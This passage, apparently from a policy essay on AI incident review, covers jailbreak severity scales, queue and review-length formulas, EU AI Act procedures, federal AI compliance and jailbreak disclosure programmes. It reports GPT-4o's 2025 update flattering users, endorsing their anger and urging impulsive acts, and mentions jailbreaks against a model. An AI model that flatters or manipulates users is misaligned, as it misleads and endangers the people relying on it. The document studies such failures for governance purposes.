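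It is awkward that the companies whose products the scale grades had a large part in writing it. On Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would have scored zero. The scale compares each jailbreak with existing tools, which is right for deciding whether to withdraw one model. But if all models become more dangerous together, each new jailbreak will still score low, and nobody who reads only the grades will notice the change.

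CNAS would also grade "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its scale before then. Other kinds of fault need other measures, which for altered photographs could include the number of people shown and whether the pictures can still be removed.

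### Why cases wait

Suppose a team can review ten cases a month, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (capacity − arrivals) months.

| Cases arriving per month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days |
| 8 | Half a month |
| 9.5 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 10 months |

The work on a case takes three days on average in every row. At 9.5 arrivals a month, a case takes two months on average and spends 95% of that time waiting. If the team could handle 11 cases a month instead of ten, the average total time would drop to 20 days. A team that is busy 95% of the time is slow, though a budget office may see spare time as wasteful.

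Ranking the cases helps at no extra cost. If 9.5 cases arrive a month, a tenth of them are urgent, and the team always takes the urgent ones next, those take about six days instead of two months. The others wait about six days longer. NHTSA had such a ranking but often did not use it. The people behind a low-ranked case should be able to see its rank and ask for a second look, and a maximum waiting time would stop urgent cases from delaying it indefinitely.

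### A rollback that was ready

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the old model back within about five days of the start of the update's rollout.

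The change to the system prompt was a good interim measure. It was quick and partial, and a fuller remedy replaced it within days. OpenAI could act so fast because it had kept an earlier version it knew was acceptable and didn't need anyone's permission. Users also lost very little, so *b* in the cost model was close to zero and there was hardly any reason to wait for more evidence.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance, however. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Users also could not see the evidence or object to either change.

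In the invented case, the previous version may have the same weakness, so restoring it might not help. The developer would then need a stricter filter, and some customers could not tolerate many false alarms from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest preparing for this by listing safety-critical customers in advance. In their scenario, a company that has raised its limit on requests restores the old limit for everyone except the listed customers, such as emergency services, and contacts any it has overlooked. They also advise developers to include the right to impose restrictions in their contracts, so that customers know about it before an incident.

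An interim measure takes effect before the developer or its customers have had a proper hearing. That is acceptable if the hearing follows within days and the measure has an end date.

### How long to keep looking

A review goes fastest if it starts with the test most likely to settle the matter. For a jailbreak, this is usually a comparison with models already on sale. The reviewer can save more time by sending the developer a written account of the problem on day 3, detailed enough to reproduce it, so that both sides can test at the same time. Customers and people harmed by the system should be able to send evidence during the same period. If an agency cannot reveal how it learned of a problem, it can usually still reveal what the model did, or let a laboratory with security clearance repeat the test.

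More testing reduces the risk of a wrong decision but prolongs the wait. Let *c* be the cost of each day of delay, under whatever restrictions are in force. Let *L* be the expected loss from a wrong decision if the reviewer decided at once. If testing removes the remaining risk at a constant rate *k*, the expected loss after *T* days is *L* · e^(−*kT*), and the total cost is:

*c* · *T* + *L* · e^(−*kT*)

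The best moment to stop is when one more day costs as much as it saves, that is, when *c* = *k* · *L* · e^(−*kT*). Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = ln(*kL*/*c*) / *k*

With *c* = 1, *L* = 100 and *k* = 0.2, each day of testing removes about 18% of the remaining risk, and the best review length is about 15 days, which gives a total loss of 20. The loss would be 42 for a five-day review and 30 for a 30-day review, so stopping ten days too soon is worse here than continuing for 15 days too long.

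| Change to the example | Best length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 20.0 |
| An interim measure cuts the cost of delay to a quarter | 22 days | 6.7 |
| Testing works twice as fast | 9 days | 11.7 |
| The loss from a wrong decision is 5 instead of 100 | 0 days | 5.0 |

The second row matters most for design because it shows that a good interim measure makes a longer review worthwhile and still cuts the total cost by two thirds. The last row supports settling minor findings on the day they arrive.

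The formula depends on *k*, which nobody knows in advance, though a testing centre could estimate it from records of when its testers found each fault. Testers also tend to find the easy faults first, so the rate probably falls during the review, which would make the estimate of the remaining risk too low. The formula also leaves out time spent in a queue, because *T* counts only days of actual work. With *c* at 1, a two-month wait adds 60 to the total before anyone has reduced the risk.

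### Decision, appeal and return

A decision takes less time if the reviewer has published the pass mark beforehand and rules only on the fault in question. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A named person would own it. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of systems stopped, because a reviewer who never changes a decision after hearing objections may not be considering them.

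The reasons for a decision help the losing side most where they answer its objections. If the developer of the hypothetical chatbot argued that a rival's model writes the same code, the reviewer should state in the decision which model they tried and what happened.

The appeal should go to a panel of people who took no part in the decision. The panel can be quick if it works from the existing record and asks only whether the facts were right, the test was suitable and the measure was no wider than necessary. Anthropic had no such appeal in June 2026. The panel should publish its rulings and apply them to later cases, because Robodebt's unpublished rulings helped only the people who had won them.

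The order that restricts a system should name the test for lifting the restriction, so that the developer can start the repair at once and ask for the test when the repair is ready. Access can return in stages, starting with vetted users. A restriction should also end if its reason disappears, for example when comparable models from other companies become widely available and the restricted system no longer offers a capability gain. Once access returns, someone has to check by a fixed date that the repair works, so that the question does not stay open as it has for Tesla's Autopilot update.

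### If the reviewer is late

Every deadline needs a default rule for what happens to the system if the review isn't finished in time. The three common rules put pressure on different parties.

| Default rule | Who has to hurry | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets approval if the reviewer is late | The reviewer | The developer submits so much material that the reviewer cannot finish |
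| A restriction expires unless the reviewer renews it | The reviewer | Officials renew it routinely |
| The system stops unless its operator shows compliance | The operator | The operator relabels the system so that the rule no longer applies |

Automatic approval is risky when the reviewer has little spare capacity. In the queue described above, a rule that approved any case still open after a month would automatically approve about 14% of cases at eight arrivals a month and about 61% at 9.5 arrivals. These figures assume that the team keeps working on late cases; if it dropped them, fewer would miss the deadline. The rule suits systems whose faults do little harm and are easy to reverse. Time spent waiting for the developer to answer the reviewer should not count toward the deadline.

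Restrictions that expire automatically suit a valuable system with a suspected but unproven fault, because users know that neglect alone will not keep the restriction in place. Requiring new evidence and a more senior official's signature for each renewal could discourage routine renewals. However, an understaffed agency may let a justified restriction lapse.

Shutting a system down unless its operator shows compliance makes most sense where the harm is serious and only the operator has the evidence. This rule would have ended Robodebt early, because the department could not have shown that averaging proved a debt. But it also shuts down sound systems whose operators are slow with paperwork, and the loss can be large if people depend on those systems.

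### The AI Act's procedure for risky systems

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these defaults. It applies when a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, has reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority evaluates the system | None |
| The operator comments on a planned order | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent |
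| The operator repairs, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | At most 15 working days |
| If it does not, the authority restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other countries | Without undue delay |
| Other countries or the Commission may object | 3 months, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice |
| If anyone objects, the Commission decides | 6 months from the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice |

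If nobody objects, the national restriction counts as justified and the other countries must act on it too, so the authority does not have to persuade the other 26. A general EU regulation on product checks gives the operator the right to comment. If urgency rules out a hearing beforehand, the authority must give the operator one as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review its order.

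The procedure sets no time limit on the first stage, which took most of the time in the Autopilot and Grok cases. An authority could evaluate a system for two years and still meet every deadline in the Act. The Commission can then take half a year to consider an objection, and in the meantime people in other countries may go on using a system that one country has restricted. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority, but it gives the operator, and not the complainant, a right to be consulted when the Commission examines the measure.

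### Comply, get a waiver or stop

The US government has tried the stricter default in its own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), gave federal agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

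For each such system, an agency must run tests before use, write an impact assessment, and have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment. It must also monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and give people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that does not meet these requirements must "safely discontinue" the AI. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and certify it again every year.

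An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by documenting that a tool does not fit the definition of high-impact AI, even if the memo presumes that it does. OPM, the government's personnel office, explains this in its advice on hiring tools.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The results were uneven:

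- The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the records for its 90 high-impact systems in use. It moved four systems back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every system that did not meet the standards. It listed one high-impact system, which removes personal details from documents.
- NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
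- The Energy Department reclassified both of its high-impact systems in use as not high-impact. They were two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory.
- Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One of the few was for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact, so it needed no waiver.

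Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected most to changes involving an identity tool for travellers. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded the tool without giving a reason and deleted earlier entries on managing its risks. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database, saying the database's results were not a principal basis for any decision.

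Inspectors also found gaps at the Agriculture Department, which had not put the minimum practices in place by the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two of five high-impact systems examined at the IRS, which help it choose cases to work on, had no documented impact assessment. The IRS agreed to complete its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to stop using systems without them.

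The threat of a shutdown evidently led agencies to complete a lot of paperwork, and it ended some uses. But agencies judged their own compliance, and relabelling a system was easier than stopping it. Some of the new labels may be correct, since an office assistant rarely makes decisions about anyone's rights. To determine which ones are, someone outside the agency would have to check each downgrade, and the agency would have to publish its reasons. The memo already requires a public summary, but enforcement is lacking.

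The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system that should have stopped cannot use the memo to have it switched off. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so an American copy of Robodebt would probably fall outside the memo.

### Objections to fast and open reviews

Reviewers who are short of time will certainly check less, as critics of deadlines say, but under the formula this can be right, because the last days of a long review may allow more harm than they prevent. The evidence from American drug approvals leaves open whether hurried decisions are worse. A sensible deadline allows one extension for a stated reason. The deadline can be shorter where the developer can undo a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

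Others worry that companies will appeal merely to gain time. If Fable 5 had stayed offline while Anthropic appealed, each extra day would have cost Anthropic money, so it would have had a strong reason to hurry. But if filing an appeal puts a dangerous system back online, the developer gains even from a hopeless appeal. The decision should therefore stay in force during an appeal. This is harsh on a developer with a good case, so the panel should be able to suspend a restriction within a day or two if the evidence behind it looks weak. Agencies can also stall by neither appealing nor complying with a ruling against them, as in Robodebt, so they too need a deadline to do one or the other.

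The most serious objection is the security risk that a full account of why a jailbreak works could teach others to use it when the developer may have no complete fix. Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades by asking researchers to hold back details until a fix is ready. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Anthropic now does this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. Most laboratories leave jailbreaks out of such programmes.

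Reviewers could publish the reasons for a decision without publishing the method of attack. For the invented jailbreak, the public would see the four scores, the models used for comparison, the measure imposed and the name of the official responsible. The developer and the appeal panel would also see the prompts. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that anyone who withholds information should state why and for how long, and that a record's existence should never be secret, even if its contents are. A small developer could then learn from the published scores what the government tolerates without learning how to attack a rival's model.

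### Review debt

Reviewing single cases quickly does not help if unresolved findings pile up from one release to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt", and the old findings may combine with new faults.

The April 2025 update shows how such a debt can arise. OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of that work had produced a test that could block a release. The update then combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Afterwards it began adding a test for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

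The backlog of unchecked models grows whenever checking takes longer than building. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks, and one team needs ten weeks to check each one. The team starts on the second model two weeks after its release, on the third after four weeks, and on the fifth after eight weeks, the day the sixth comes out. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every laboratory publish how long it takes to build and to check its models, so that outsiders can see the gap.

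*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) scores an organisation's decision-making as the average of six abilities, such as human oversight and learning from feedback, multiplied by (1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of unresolved risk. In the paper's example, the six abilities average 0.82 and *P* is 0.10, which gives a score of 0.738. If every ability improves by 5% while *P* rises to 0.16, the score falls to 0.723. Under this model, an organisation can improve all six abilities and still make worse decisions because unresolved risk has grown. The model is a formal proposal that nobody has tested in a real organisation, and the numbers are illustrative.

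A developer can limit the backlog of unresolved findings by refusing to release a model with any open finding above a certain severity, and by requiring a named person to accept each remaining finding in writing, with a date for resolving it. For jailbreaks, the threshold would come from the severity scale. Staff under pressure to ship might then close findings too easily, so an outside evaluator should reopen a random sample of closed findings after each release and publish how many were still unresolved.
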